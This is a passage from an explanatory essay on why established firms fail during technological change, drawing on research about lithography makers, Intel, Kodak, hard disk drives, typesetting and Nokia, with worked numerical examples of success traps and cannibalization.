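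But Kasper lacked some component knowledge as well as architectural knowledge. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that it failed to learn how to build a more accurate gap mechanism. It also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed its top managers several times in the late 1970s.

### Right about every part

Perkin-Elmer's engineers compared their scanning aligners with steppers and accurately forecast how the individual components of both would improve. They still reached the wrong conclusion because they did not see that better resists and better lenses would together give steppers a decisive advantage. They needed somebody to ask what the improvements would do in combination, not more accurate forecasts of each component.

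The wider industry made a related mistake about the limits of optical lithography. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructs the calculation from two standard formulas:

- Resolution (the smallest printable image) = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture
- Depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

Numerical aperture measures lens size. Depth of focus is how far the wafer can be from the ideal plane before the image blurs. The constant k₁ depends on the lens, the resist and the manufacturing process. In the late 1970s, experts took k₁ to be about 1 and k₂ to be 0.5.

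Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. Setting the expression for depth of focus equal to three times the one for resolution cancels the wavelength, so the largest useful aperture is k₂ ÷ 3k₁, or about 0.167. That was also roughly the most that the mirrors in a scanning aligner could achieve. At a wavelength of 240 nanometers, the shortest that experts considered practical, this aperture limits resolution to 1.44 microns. The experts concluded that X-rays or electron beams would soon take over, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

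The formulas were correct, but the value of 0.167 depended on the machines and customers of the day. Steppers used glass lenses, which could be larger than the mirrors. Nikon and Canon then improved those lenses far beyond expectations, while chipmakers learned to manage with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution. The change in depth of focus alone raises the largest useful aperture to 0.5 and lowers the limit at the same wavelength to 0.48 microns. Better resists and tighter process control later reduced k₁ as well. The forecasters were therefore wrong about a component and their customers as well as the architecture. Engineers can easily mistake limits like these for laws of physics, because the formula looks the same whichever machine the numbers come from.

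GCA, which led the first generation of steppers, also at first called Nikon's rival machine a copy. It later recognized the threat but still could not build a competitive machine. GCA had organized its engineers by component and arranged communication between departments around its first stepper. Nikon had changed how the optical system worked with the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA were responsible for understanding such interactions.

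Nikon also had fast-growing customers close to home, an advantage unrelated to GCA's organization. Chuma and Aoshima point out in *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* that Japanese chipmakers came to hold at least 90 percent of the market for an important type of memory chip in the 1980s. Nikon became the leading stepper maker in Japan in 1983 and in the world by 1990. It might have overtaken GCA even if GCA had understood its own machine.

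### How much the case can prove

Henderson and Clark call architecture critical in the decline of Kasper, Perkin-Elmer and GCA, but say that other factors contributed each time. Their evidence for its importance comes mostly from interviews in 1987 and 1988, when everyone already knew which firms had won. Sending the histories back to participants would correct a wrong date, but it would not stop engineers from agreeing on an explanation that became obvious only later. Henderson and Clark also chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of established firms in difficulty, so their study cannot show how often architectural changes defeat such firms in general.

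The reasoning could also be circular. If researchers look harder for changed links between parts whenever an established firm has failed, architectural innovation will seem more dangerous than it is. This risk is somewhat lower because Clark had developed the concept in other industries and the study describes which interactions changed in each generation. In a stricter test, engineers would classify the changes before anyone knew the results.

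Later statistics give partial support. Adner and Kapoor followed 31 firms to 2005, using some of Henderson's data. In their yearly figures, a firm that had sold an earlier generation of machines had roughly half the market share of an otherwise similar newcomer. When they compared total sales over the life of each generation, the estimated difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out no difference. Neither result isolates architecture as the cause, since established firms may also have weaker incentives to invest in a technology that replaces their own. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, warns that testing the incentive theory alone will give misleading results if organizational problems matter too.

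### Nikon, Canon and ASML

Events after 1990 are a useful check on Henderson and Clark's explanation, which they had formed beforehand. Nikon and Canon together held 70 to 75 percent of the market until about 1995. ASML, a Dutch company that former Philips employees started in 1984, had less than 10 percent in 1990. By the first half of 2002, after buying an American competitor, ASML had 45 percent, Nikon 31 percent and Canon 20 percent. Chuma and Aoshima interviewed people at all three companies to find out why.

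One change in this period fits the theory well. Manufacturers moved from steppers to scanners, which scan the mask's image across each area of the wafer before stepping to the next. Adner and Kapoor classify this as an architectural innovation. An engineer at Canon told Chuma and Aoshima that 90 percent of the know-how used to solve problems came from rules of thumb and only 10 percent from theory. Most of the rules learned on steppers did not work on scanners.

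ASML probably faced the same difficulty, but it had fewer things to change at once. It had used the same machine body since 1991, and its later steppers already had the lens reduction ratio that its scanners would need. Nikon and Canon changed the ratio when they introduced scanners, so they had to redesign lenses and moving stages together.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Nikon and Canon did not dismiss scanners as Kasper had dismissed Canon's aligner, and a design director at one of the Japanese companies openly expected to lose to ASML in software. Good software had to suit each chipmaker's manufacturing process, and Japanese chipmakers had long kept those processes secret from their suppliers. ASML also worked closely with IMEC, a Belgian research institute. In 1999, staff from five resist makers and five chipmakers joined an IMEC project that used an ASML machine to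 find suitable resists and masks. Chuma and Aoshima consider this collaboration a major advantage because, as machines neared the limits of physics, they depended more on materials and processes that no lithography company controlled.

Henderson and Clark defined architectural knowledge for a product that a single organization develops. One could extend the term from one machine to the whole factory to describe this case, but if it also covers customers, suppliers and research institutes, it can account for almost any failure and therefore explains very little.

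ASML fits a simple version of the theory poorly, because it had been selling steppers for years and was hardly a newcomer. Its organization may have helped. Philips and the German lens maker Carl Zeiss developed many of the main parts, while ASML's own engineers set the specifications and made the parts work together. They also tested most units on a stripped-down machine to find harmful interactions before final assembly. Much of the company's work dealt with such interactions, which almost nobody at GCA had been responsible for.

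Many people in the industry credit ASML's success to its modular design, in which units interfere with one another as little as possible. Chuma and Aoshima doubt that this was the main cause, because Nikon and Canon had caught up on production time by 2001 and even ASML's machines needed weeks of adjustment. Chuma later suggests in *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry* that even incomplete modularity helps in a different way, by making it easier for people to communicate during trial-and-error development.

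ASML has stayed ahead through further changes. In 2001 it shipped a machine with two wafer tables, so it could measure one wafer while exposing another. ASML's *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* credits this design with speeding the company's move to immersion lithography, which puts liquid between the lens and the wafer. ASML then persisted with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, a much more radical change that took more than €6 billion of research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. Few competitors could have afforded that, however well they understood their machines.

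Past sales now protect ASML too. In November 2026 Canon announced a scanner for an older type of lithography that is about as fast as ASML's best equivalent. 王 (2026) explains in *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？* that a chipmaker already using ASML machines would have to check that Canon's could align new layers with the ones ASML's had printed. Buying another ASML machine avoids much of that work.

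## How the success trap reduces the search for alternatives

A chipmaker that buys another ASML machine to avoid this work may not be wrong about Canon's machines. It has become good at using ASML's, which makes another ASML machine more valuable to it. An organization can make many sensible choices like this and end up with little experience with the alternatives.

A success trap is a cycle in which good results from a known approach draw effort away from trying others. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call this a "competency trap". An organization does well with an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and gets better at it, and never gains enough experience with a superior procedure to make it worth using.

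Practice can improve results a great deal. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft factories, where labor costs fell with the number of airframes built, roughly according to this formula:

- Labor cost of the nth airframe = labor cost of the first × n⁻ᵃ

The constant a is larger for a factory that learns faster. If a is 0.32, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by about 20 percent, and the thousandth airframe takes about 11 percent of the labor of the first. A better design would still have to start with its own expensive first airframe.

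New approaches have other disadvantages. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, notes that the returns from exploration are less certain than those from exploitation, take longer to arrive and often appear further from the people who did the work. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, add that an organization whose decision makers change often is likely to put little value on distant returns. Rivals can also copy a successful discovery, while the explorer alone bears the losses from its failures. An organization also needs some skill in a new field to judge its value, so staying out makes it harder to recognize what the field offers.

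Managers can fall into a success trap even when their picture of the world is accurate, because practice makes the known approach better. Cognitive inertia, by contrast, involves an outdated picture. Managers in a success trap may measure both approaches correctly and find that the old one earns more today. They may even suspect that the new one would eventually be better, but lack the time or money to become good at it. The success trap and cognitive inertia often occur together, as they probably did at Polaroid, where the profits from film supported the belief that it would stay profitable.

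An organization can also lose alternatives as its members come to agree. In a computer model that March built, 50 people hold beliefs about 30 facts. They gradually adopt the organization's official beliefs, while the official beliefs shift toward those of the people who are right more often. Organizations end up knowing more when their members adopt the official beliefs slowly, because disagreement lasts long enough for the organization to learn from it. Once everyone agrees, learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are false. People in a real firm can sometimes check a belief against reality, but nobody in the model can, so the model may exaggerate the effect.

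### Why a short trial favors the old approach

Suppose an old approach returns 10 in every period. A new one returns 4 in the first period, 6 in the second, 8 in the third and so on, up to a maximum of 20. The new approach eventually returns twice as much per period, but a firm that tries it for two periods will collect 10 instead of the 20 the old one would have returned, and will probably drop it. The totals are equal only after seven periods, at 70 each.

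If practice also raises the old approach's return by 0.5 a period, to 10.5, 11 and so on, the new approach needs nine periods to catch up in total return, with both at 108.

| Total return after | Old approach, constant | Old approach, improving | New approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 20 | 20.5 | 10 |
| 4 periods | 40 | 43 | 28 |
| 7 periods | 70 | 80.5 | 70 |
| 9 periods | 90 | 108 | 108 |

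A longer trial would help a firm that doesn't know how the new returns will grow, but not a manager who knows all these numbers and expects to change jobs after six periods. In that time the old approach brings in 60, even if its returns stay constant, and the new one brings in only 54.

The result also depends on how fast the firm learns. If the new return rose by 4 a period instead of 2, the new approach would catch up with the constant old one after four periods, at 40 each. Levitt and March therefore expect fewer traps where organizations learn new routines quickly or where the new routine is far better, and more traps where organizations choose between routines quickly, since a quick choice relies on early results.

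The old approach is not always a trap, though. If its return kept rising by 0.5 a period, it would reach 20 in period 21, and by period 32 its total return would again equal that of the new approach. Whether to switch depends on how long the improvements last and how far ahead the firm is looking. An AI laboratory deciding how much longer to rely on larger pre-training runs faces the same uncertainty.

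### The failure trap

Some organizations have the opposite problem. In what Levinthal and March call the failure trap, an organization abandons each new approach too soon and replaces it with another, which also fails. They say this happens because most new ideas are bad, even good ones usually perform poorly until people have practiced them, and organizations are slow to lower their expectations after disappointing results.

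In the example above, a firm that started a different new approach every two periods would earn 4, 6, 4, 6 and so on, an average of 5 a period. That is half of what it would have earned by keeping the old approach. Even if all the new approaches were excellent, the firm would never find out, because it would drop each one after two periods.

Firms in either trap may run trials that are too short, but the two traps need opposite treatments. Levinthal and March suggest that a rapid rise in an organization's aspirations, or even overestimating the value of exploration, can break the success trap. Lower aspirations or an exceptionally good new idea can break the failure trap. Advice to experiment more would therefore hurt a firm that already changes course every year.

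### Airlines and trucking after deregulation

When a whole industry faces the same change on a known date, researchers can more easily test whether success makes firms slow to change. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) uses the deregulation of American airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. Federal agencies had controlled prices and entry in both industries for more than forty years. After deregulation, some airlines began routing passengers through hub airports or selling cheap tickets with limited service, and truckers had to compete on price.

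The study covered 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms for five years before deregulation and five years after. Audia and colleagues measured past success by comparing each firm's profit as a share of sales with the industry median. They measured persistence by how little seven financial and operating ratios, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile, varied in the five years after deregulation. They also accounted for a firm's size, its mix of business and any change of chief executive around the time of deregulation.

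| Estimated effect, in standard deviations | Airlines | Trucking firms |
|---|---|---|
| Past success on persistence | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Persistence on change in performance | −0.82 | −0.13 |

A standard deviation measures how much firms typically differ. An airline whose past success was one standard deviation higher than another's was 0.83 standard deviations more persistent. In trucking, the effect of past success on persistence and the effect of persistence on performance were both much smaller, and the second was only borderline statistically significant.

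The link between success and persistence is more convincing than the link between persistence and decline. Firms with unusually high profits in one period tend to have lower profits in the next, whatever they do. Because the successful firms were also more persistent, this return toward the average may explain some of their decline. Including past performance in the models of the decline would have helped separate this effect from the effect of persistence, but Audia and colleagues did not include it.

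The measure of persistence is also imperfect, because an airline that adopted a new strategy immediately and then kept to it would have stable ratios and count as persistent. The airline sample includes only companies that held certificates throughout the ten years, so it misses any that collapsed quickly. Still, Audia and colleagues cite earlier studies of railroads, savings and loan associations and liberal arts colleges in which persistence after a major change was also associated with worse results.

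### A laboratory version

Audia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 168 final-year university students managed a simulated mobile-phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year. The students started with 7 percent of the market and aimed for 25 percent. To control who succeeded, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and gave each group advice of a different quality, so that some did much better than others.

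For the first eight rounds the market grew quickly, and heavy spending on advertising and sales staff worked well. The government in the game then removed regional barriers to competition, and growth slowed. Price cuts and alliances with other companies now worked better. The students had received several warnings that deregulation was coming.

The more successful students were more likely to keep increasing their spending on advertising and sales staff. The effect of success on this persistence was 0.40 standard deviations, and the effect of persistence on the change in profit was −0.74. The second figure is weak evidence about real companies, because the researchers had written the rules so that the old strategy would stop working.

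The experiment is more informative about why people persisted. Successful students set higher goals, were more satisfied and had more confidence in themselves and their strategy. They bought about as much information as the others, but less of it came from executives who had criticized their company's decisions. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, the effect of success on persistence fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. Most students noticed the change in regulation, and those who were more aware of it were no less persistent.

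These explanations are closer to cognitive inertia than to the pure success trap. The game's formulas determined what advertising would earn, so the students could not make the old strategy work again by practicing it. The study of airlines and truckers allows for real gains from practice but did not measure what managers believed. The two studies are good evidence that success leads to persistence, but they don't show how often the success trap affects managers whose beliefs are accurate.

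### How Intel left memory chips

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968 to make memory chips, when most computers stored data in magnetic cores. Andy Grove joined on the first day and later ran the company. Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment*, which quotes Grove's memoir at length, recounts that the first two chips did not sell well. The third was a great success, and Intel briefly had almost the whole market.

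In 1970 a small team at Intel began work on microprocessors, chips that carry out a program's instructions, starting with one for a calculator. For years managers regarded microprocessors as a sideline. The memory developers had a new building in Oregon, while the processor designers worked in a corner of a production plant that they shared with manufacturing staff.

Japanese companies began to win the memory market in the early 1980s with better and cheaper chips. According to Rumelt in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, Intel's share of the market for its main type of memory chip fell from over 80 percent in the 1970s to 2–3 percent by 1984. Intel's managers at first refused to believe reports about Japanese quality. After confirming the reports, they improved their own chips and looked for specialized products that might sell at a higher price.

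Grove recalled two beliefs that made it almost impossible to discuss leaving the memory business. One was that Intel needed memories as "technology drivers". Its engineers worked out each new manufacturing process on memory chips, which were easier to test, before using it for other products. This was a real benefit of experience with memories and a reason to keep making them. The other belief, that customers wanted a supplier with a full range of products, turned out to be wrong. When Intel told its customers it was leaving, most had already found other suppliers, and some said Intel had taken a long time to decide.

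Intel could afford the delay because its microprocessors were successful. IBM had chosen an Intel processor for its 1981 personal computer, and the resulting sales covered Intel's losses on memory chips until orders collapsed in mid-1984. Tedlow (2005) reports in *The education of Andy Grove* that Intel's profit fell from $198 million in 1984 to less than $2 million in 1985.

*Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) is a teaching case about whether Intel should leave the memory business, a choice its top managers faced by the end of 1984. They were still arguing in the middle of 1985, when Grove asked Moore, then chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore said the new chief would get Intel out of memories, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. They needed another year to carry this out. The manager in charge of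 memories could not accept the decision and moved to another job. His successor persuaded Grove to continue research on a product that neither of them planned to sell. In 1986 Intel dismissed about 8,000 people and lost more than $180 million by Tedlow's account, or $173 million by Rumelt's. It returned to profit the following year.

Long before Grove and Moore decided to leave the memory business, Intel's production planners and finance staff were meeting regularly to divide factory capacity among products, and they gave more and more of it to those that earned the most. By the time of the decision, only one of Intel's eight plants was still making memory chips.

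The planners were exploiting a product that had already proved profitable. The same rule would have given microprocessors nothing in 1970, when they had no profits to compare. Intel could make the change because it had paid for a small, uncertain project fifteen years earlier and kept it going.

The case for leaving the memory business was also less one-sided than Grove made it seem. Rumelt points out that memory sales covered their direct costs in most years, and that Grove judged the business after adding a share of company overhead to those costs. Some engineers proposed an efficient $100 million factory for the next generation of memory chips. Rumelt thinks it would not have made large profits but would have kept Intel at the front of manufacturing efficiency.

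### Tied to one processor line

Intel's next processor, the 386, came out in 1985. IBM had long insisted that Intel license its designs to other chipmakers, but this time Intel refused. IBM adopted the chip only after its rival Compaq did. During Grove's eleven years as chief executive, Intel's sales grew by nearly 30 percent a year.

The 386 was an x86 processor, and people who used Microsoft's operating systems on personal computers needed an x86-compatible processor. Rumelt puts Intel's gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, at 50 to 60 percent in the 1990s and early 2000s, when most chipmakers had 3 to 22 percent. Intel designed its chips and factories together to make these processors faster, and from 1990 to 2009 it was about 18 months ahead of its competitors in manufacturing.

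This work prepared Intel poorly for other kinds of chip. Its design rules suited the fast, compact circuits of a general-purpose processor, but graphics chips need to move large amounts of data in parallel. According to Rumelt, this is why the i740, Intel's 1998 graphics chip, fell short of Nvidia's. Phone makers wanted the processor, radios, camera processing and power management on a single chip. Qualcomm supplied such chips, but Intel's phone chips of 2012 and 2013 did not combine all these functions.

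Intel's high margins also made new businesses look unattractive. It applied strict profit requirements to new projects, and its chief executive Paul Otellini turned down Apple's request to make the processor for the iPhone. Intel may have been right that a dollar spent on x86 would earn more in the near term, and an organization with accurate beliefs can fall into the success trap this way. But Rumelt also describes behavior that looks more like cognitive inertia. Planners expected smaller and cheaper x86 processors to overtake rival designs eventually, and they tried to build graphics processors out of many x86 cores.

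Intel's attempt to sell AI chips also failed. By then, its earlier failure in graphics had become much more damaging, because AI developers were training neural networks on graphics processors.

Intel next lost its lead in manufacturing, but the theory explains this loss less well. Intel could not count on extreme ultraviolet machines being ready for the chips it planned for 2016 and 2017. It tried to make much smaller features with the older light source by printing some layers in several steps, and it introduced new materials at the same time. By 2018 too few of the chips worked, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a successful rival process. Intel had taken a large technical risk, so it is hard to call this a failure to explore. Its past success probably did slow the recovery, because extreme ultraviolet lithography required close work with outside suppliers and Intel was used to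 its own design software and rules.

Intel's board forced out its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, in late 2024 after a quarterly loss of $16.6 billion, and appointed Lip-Bu Tan the following March. The company is now trying to compete with TSMC in making chips for other designers. Rumelt argues that it will have to accept processor designs other than x86 and the software tools that customers already use. Intel therefore has to give up some of the habits that once made its factories so good.

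### Too little exploration or bad luck?

Grove wrote in *Only the Paranoid Survive* that business success "contains the seeds of its own destruction", meaning that it attracts competitors. Yet he did more than anyone to concentrate Intel on a single product line. That was often the right decision. In 1991 he seriously considered switching to RISC, a simpler type of processor design that engineers across the industry admired. Two colleagues, Dennis Carter and Craig Kinnie, persuaded him that the switch would throw away an extremely profitable franchise, and he later told Tedlow, "We almost wrecked the company."

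Intel kept to x86 in 1991 and again when Apple wanted a phone chip, and it would be too simple to call the first choice wise and the second a trap. Levinthal and March admit that the best balance between exploration and exploitation is hard to specify, and Ide (2021) warns that companies that pursue every possible innovation can exhaust their employees' motivation. In the simulations in *Counteracting the success trap in publicly owned corporations*, restraining exploration works better when a firm's environment is stable, and encouraging it works better when the environment is turbulent. *Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature* suggests, based on a model, that success does more harm when it comes early, because skill at exploration takes a long time to develop.

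A single missed opportunity is weak evidence that a firm explored too little. Suppose one in ten new approaches works. A firm that tries only one will find nothing 90 percent of the time, but a firm that tries five independent approaches will still find nothing 59 percent of the time. The firm that tries one is therefore only about one and a half times as likely to find nothing as the firm that tries five.

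Evidence about how a firm made its decisions is more useful. Any of these findings would suggest too little exploration:

- The firm gave new approaches less time to pay off than its current approach had needed.
- Extra money for experiments already under way was likely to earn more than extra money for the established product, on the information available then.
- The proposals that the firm rejected, including those that later flopped, did better elsewhere on average than the ones it accepted.
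- Similar firms that explored more did better on average, counting the ones that went out of business.

Intel meets the first condition fairly well. Its original memory business needed three products before one sold in volume, and the profit requirements Intel later applied to new ventures might have ended that business after the second product. The evidence on the other conditions is incomplete. Intel did try graphics, phones and AI, so its attempts may have been too close to x86 rather than too few. Apple's offer is famous because the iPhone sold so well, and nobody has published a list of everything else Intel turned down.

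## Organizations that foresaw the change and still failed

Intel turned down the iPhone before anyone knew how well it would sell. Other companies forecast a change correctly, in one case more than twenty years ahead, and still failed. One reason is cannibalization, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its existing one, so the firm gains less from the change than a newcomer would. A change can also greatly reduce the value of factories, shops and skills that took decades to build. Sometimes top managers know what has to happen but receive false reports about how the work is going.

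### Kodak's first two transitions

George Eastman founded the company that became Kodak in 1879, when photographers worked with glass plates. In 1888 he introduced the Kodak, a $25 camera that came with film for 100 snapshots. The company would develop and print the pictures and reload the camera for $10. It was called the Eastman Dry Plate and Film Company until 1892, which suggests that its film partly replaced its own dry plates.

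Kodak went on to sell cameras for as little as a dollar and made its profit on film. In the 1930s its laboratories developed Kodachrome, one of the first successful color films. Color was a difficult problem in chemistry, but it suited the rest of the business because Kodak could sell color film through the same drugstores and every picture still used up film. Neither transition required Kodak to give up its main source of profit, since the first created that source and the second added to it.

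### A correct forecast

Vinokurova and Rahul Kapoor reconstructed Kodak's later decisions from annual reports, internal documents and interviews with 27 people closely involved. In 1975 Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, completed a prototype of the first portable digital camera. Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it, because it would have been expensive, its resolution was low, and managers doubted that people wanted to look at photographs on a television. Some also worried about its effect on film. In the 1950s C.E.K. Mees, the founding director of Kodak's research laboratories, had told colleagues working on photocopiers "I hate to see you doing it", because he thought their work would help others displace film.

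In 1978, Kodak forecast internally that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. Digital cameras caught up with film cameras in sales volume in 2002.

Kodak also acted on what it expected. From the early 1980s it spent a third of its research budget on digital technology, and it set up separate business units to sell the results. In 1986 it built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels. The professional digital cameras it introduced in 1991 cost $20,000 to $25,000, and by 1994 it had sold 974, for at most about $24 million. Kodak's managers expected consumer electronics to have much lower profit margins than film, so they also looked for other businesses. In 1988 they paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, hoping to use Kodak's knowledge of chemicals to develop medicines.

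Consumers were slow to buy digital cameras. A frame of 35-millimeter film recorded the equivalent of 18 to 20 million pixels, while the electronic camera that Sony demonstrated in 1981 recorded 279,300. Kodak therefore tried products that combined the two technologies. The Photo CD of 1992 held scans of film pictures, which people could view on a television through a player costing $350 to $500. It was best suited to businesses that handle many pictures, such as real estate firms. Kodak instead aimed it at consumers because its consumer division was the largest and could spend the most on promotion, but few consumers wanted it.

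In 1993 Kodak's board dismissed the chief executive and hired George Fisher from Motorola, the first outsider in the job. Fisher disposed of the drug and chemical businesses to concentrate on photography. "We thought that digital would come fast," he said later. He expected digital products to break even in 1997, but they lost $440 million that year.

Kodak's consumer digital cameras became profitable in the second half of 2003, and the company had the largest share of the American market in 2004 and 2005. But the profits were too small to save it. Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive who became Kodak's chief executive in 2005, invested in home printers with cheap ink while the company was also paying to close film factories. Kodak ran short of cash and sought bankruptcy protection in 2012.

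### Two accounts of Kodak

Most writers on Kodak blame inertia, but Vinokurova disagrees.

| | Usual account | Vinokurova's account |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Kodak underestimated digital photography | Kodak forecast the replacement of film in 1978 |
| Investment | It spent too little because it wanted to protect film | It spent a third of its research budget on digital technology from the early 1980s |
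| Products | It failed to develop the new skills it needed | It sold dozens of digital products and led the American camera market for two years |
| Willingness to change | It remained a film company | It bought a drug company, hired two outside chief executives and looked for a buyer for itself |
| Cause of failure | Inertia | Film profits set too high a standard, nobody knew which digital business would pay, and film kept thriving |

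The documents support Vinokurova on Kodak's foresight and investment, but the disagreement about why Kodak failed is partly about terminology. Until the late 1990s, Kodak's leaders judged digital projects by whether they could match the profits from film. Vinokurova calls this a high aspiration, while other researchers would call it inertia. Vinokurova's review of their work lists the use of existing financial measures as one cause of inertia.

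Heavy spending is also weak evidence that a company is free of inertia, since Polaroid spent heavily on digital imaging and still steered that work toward prints. Kodak's hybrid products likewise kept customers buying film. In the one case where Vinokurova sees inertia, Kodak built an excellent photocopier in the 1970s but held back from the business because copier companies made money differently from Kodak. Vinokurova's interviewees had worked at Kodak for 24 years on average and may remember its efforts generously, although Vinokurova checked their accounts against documents.

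Vinokurova's case is stronger on timing. Digital cameras went on sale in the mid-1980s, but the consumer market did not take off until the late 1990s, and film sales kept growing in the meantime. Vinokurova uses "illusion of resilience" for a period like this, when an old technology does well only because its replacement is late. If Kodak had moved faster in 1985, it would probably have lost more money. The forecast was right about the decade in which film would lose, but it did not cover what to sell until then.

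### When it pays to wait

Kodak had reason to worry about film. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from an old product. A new one would earn 80 a year, take 60 from the old one, and cost the equivalent of 30 a year to develop. If the incumbent launches it and has the market to itself, it will earn 40 + 80 − 30 = 90, less than it earns now. An entrant with no old product would gain 80 − 30 = 50.

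Suppose also that if two firms sell the new product, competition cuts each one's earnings from it to 25. That is less than the cost of 30, so neither firm will launch if the other already has.

| | Incumbent keeps only the old product | Incumbent launches the new product |
|---|---|---|
| No rival will ever launch | 100 | 90 |
| A rival will launch unless the incumbent does so first | 40 | 90 |
| A rival has already launched | 40 | 35 |

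The incumbent should launch only in the second situation, where it can preempt the rival. In all three situations, it may know exactly how good the new product is, but it also needs to know whether and when a rival will enter. *Disruptive Timing* examines this problem with a more elaborate model, in which an entrant can delay or deter the incumbent's response by choosing when to enter. Google faces a similar calculation when a chat assistant answers questions that would otherwise bring in search advertising revenue.

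### Measuring cannibalization in hard disk drives

An incumbent may be slow because it fears cannibalizing its existing sales or because it is bad at making the new product. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, separated these causes for makers of hard disk drives. The disks shrank in steps from 14 inches across to 2.5, and each step required new designs and assembly lines. About half of the major incumbents never moved to the next size, and those that moved did so about two years after the entrants.

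Igami's 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* focuses on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and therefore how much a new drive would reduce sales of a firm's old ones. From these estimates and production costs, Igami calculated the profit each firm could expect for any number of competitors. Igami then estimated the one-time costs of adopting the new drives by finding the values that best explained when firms adopted them, entered the market or left it.

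With this model, Igami could rerun the industry's history with one motive removed at a time:

- To remove cannibalization, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms. One made old drives, and the other could launch new ones without caring what happened to the first. Incumbents then adopted much sooner.
- To remove preemption, Igami had firms treat the future number of competitors as something they could not influence. Incumbents then fell further behind, so the wish to get in before rivals had been speeding them up.
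- To remove differences in cost, Igami gave incumbents and entrants the same cost of adoption. Incumbents again fell further behind, because their costs had been lower.

In the published version, cannibalization explains at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. The draft's estimate was 51 percent of the gap in timing, so the figure depends somewhat on how one sets up the model. The other two motives worked in the incumbents' favor and the effects do not add up to 100 percent, so the remaining 43 percent does not measure inertia.

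The draft's estimates also resemble the third situation in the example. An incumbent's chance of adopting in a given year peaked at 37 percent around 1988 and then dropped to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and another firm could expect little profit from making them too.

Igami assumed that every firm knew in advance how demand and production costs would develop. The study therefore shows that incumbents could lag even with perfect foresight about the technology, but not that the real ones had it. If incumbents were more pessimistic than entrants, their pessimism would probably appear in the model as a higher cost of adoption. The estimated cost was lower for incumbents, so any such pessimism was too small to cancel their advantages. However, the entrants' cost includes the expense of setting up in the industry, so the comparison is not quite fair to them,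 and Igami allows that they may have been better at the innovation itself.

### Assets that keep their value

Kodak did badly even after its digital cameras had become popular, which fear of cannibalizing its film sales cannot explain. The company had earned most of its money from the film, paper and processing that customers kept buying for years after they bought a camera. Customers with digital cameras no longer needed these, so Kodak earned little after selling the camera.

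Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to make money from a technology, such as factories, a sales force, a repair service or a brand. Kodak had already struggled without them in the copier business. Its 1976 copier was so good that David Kearns, who later ran Xerox, compared its arrival to an atomic bomb. But customers rented copiers and paid by the copy, so a supplier needed a national sales and service organization. Xerox had one, while Kodak was used to selling through dealers and did not build one that could challenge Xerox. Kodak sold the business in 1997.

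In typesetting, by contrast, established firms did survive. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, as the industry moved from casting type in hot metal to photographic machines and then to digital ones, some of which used lasers. Each change made much of the established firms' engineering knowledge obsolete. They invested in the new machines but often built worse ones than the entrants did, and by the reasoning of the previous sections they should have disappeared.

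Typefaces helped to protect the established firms. Newspapers wanted their headlines to look the same after they changed machines, and the established firms owned large libraries of typefaces that they could adapt to each new kind of machine. An entrant with a better machine still had to license typefaces or draw its own, and customers might not accept substitutes. This gave the established firms time to improve a poor first product.

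An asset protects a firm in this way only if customers still need it after the change and rivals cannot easily get it elsewhere. Typefaces met both conditions through several changes. Kodak's film factories failed the first condition, and they became a burden as sales fell because their fixed costs were spread over less film. Kodak's brand and its place in shops probably helped it sell digital cameras, but Sony and Canon had well-known brands too. Kodak's patents kept their value better, and it earned substantial revenue by licensing them to other camera makers.

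Skills can also keep their value by moving to another industry. Fujifilm, Kodak's smaller Japanese rival, spent about the same share of its sales on research as Kodak and survived the end of film by applying its knowledge of chemistry to medicines and cosmetics, among other things. Kodak also tried to move into medicines by buying Sterling Drug, but gave up the business after about six years. The comparison does not prove that Kodak should have kept Sterling, which had disappointed the board, and two companies are too few to show that diversification saved Fujifilm.

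Managers can ask in advance which of their assets customers of the new technology would still pay for. The answer depends on the change, so an organization that survives one transition may not survive the next. Kodak's film factories and the drugstores that sold its film were as useful for color film as they had been for black and white.

### Nokia's managers and the bad news

Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, succeeded with digital phones and then with early smartphones. In 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, Nokia sold 49 percent of the world's smartphones and Apple sold 3 percent. By 2010, Nokia's share had fallen to 34 percent and Apple's had risen to 16 percent, and Nokia was still trying to produce a phone as good as Apple's.

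Nokia's top managers knew the iPhone was coming. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) conducted 76 interviews with the company's managers and engineers and with outside experts. Senior strategy staff said they had known about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications for it. When a market review warned that Nokia had no touch screens, the chief executive forwarded the message to his subordinates, writing, "Please take action on this." Confidential documents from the period confirmed that top managers gave touch screens high priority.

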